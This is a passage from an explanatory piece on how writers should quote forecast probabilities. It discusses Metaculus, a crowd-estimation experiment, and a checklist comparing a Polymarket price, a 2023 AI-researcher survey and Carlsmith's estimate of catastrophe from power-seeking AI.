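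Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities without betting money, goes further than adding labels. It hides the combined forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the first few answers don't influence later ones. A 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues provides good evidence for this concern. They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the length of the Swiss border. When students saw one another's answers, their estimates became more similar and they grew more confident, but they did not become more accurate as a group.

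Hiding early forecasts also prevents people from quoting a number based on three people's first guesses, though Metaculus may not have intended this benefit. But the site reveals the forecast after a set time, when an obscure question may still have few forecasters. Waiting for a minimum number of forecasters would be better for readers. Prediction markets can't hide early prices from traders, because people need to see a price before they can trade. But they could keep a new market's percentage out of search results, charts and social media posts until a minimum number of people have traded.

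### A checklist for three similar numbers

A writer can ask four questions about a probability before repeating it. They are applied here to a market price, a survey median and a model's output, which look almost the same without labels.

| | Polymarket, 6% | AI researchers, 5% | Carlsmith, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| What event, and by when? | Three of six severe shocks to the AI industry by the end of 2026 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI, with no date | An existential catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI by 2070 |
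| Whose number is it, and from when? | Traders, 10 October 2026 | Median of one randomly chosen group in a 2023 survey | One philosopher, 2021 |
| How far would another reasonable default move it? | Unknown without the spread and depth | To 10% with another wording | Anywhere from about 0.1% to about 40% |
| Has it changed since? | It can change every minute, and was 12% in August | AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 | He raised it to above 10% in 2022 |

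The gap in the Polymarket column is a reason to check the order book before quoting the price. If the bid and ask were 5 and 7 cents, with substantial orders at both, a journalist could write that "traders on Polymarket see about a 6% chance of at least three severe shocks to the AI industry this year, such as Nvidia losing half its value". If they were 2 and 10 cents, she would do better to write that traders think such a collapse is unlikely, without giving a percentage.

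Writers can report the survey result accurately in a sentence only slightly longer than the usual one: "In 2023, the typical AI researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded."

Carlsmith's 5% estimate shouldn't be cited alone, because he no longer holds it. A fair citation would be: "In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, with lower and higher inputs giving a range of 0.1% to 40%. A year later, he raised his estimate to above 10%."
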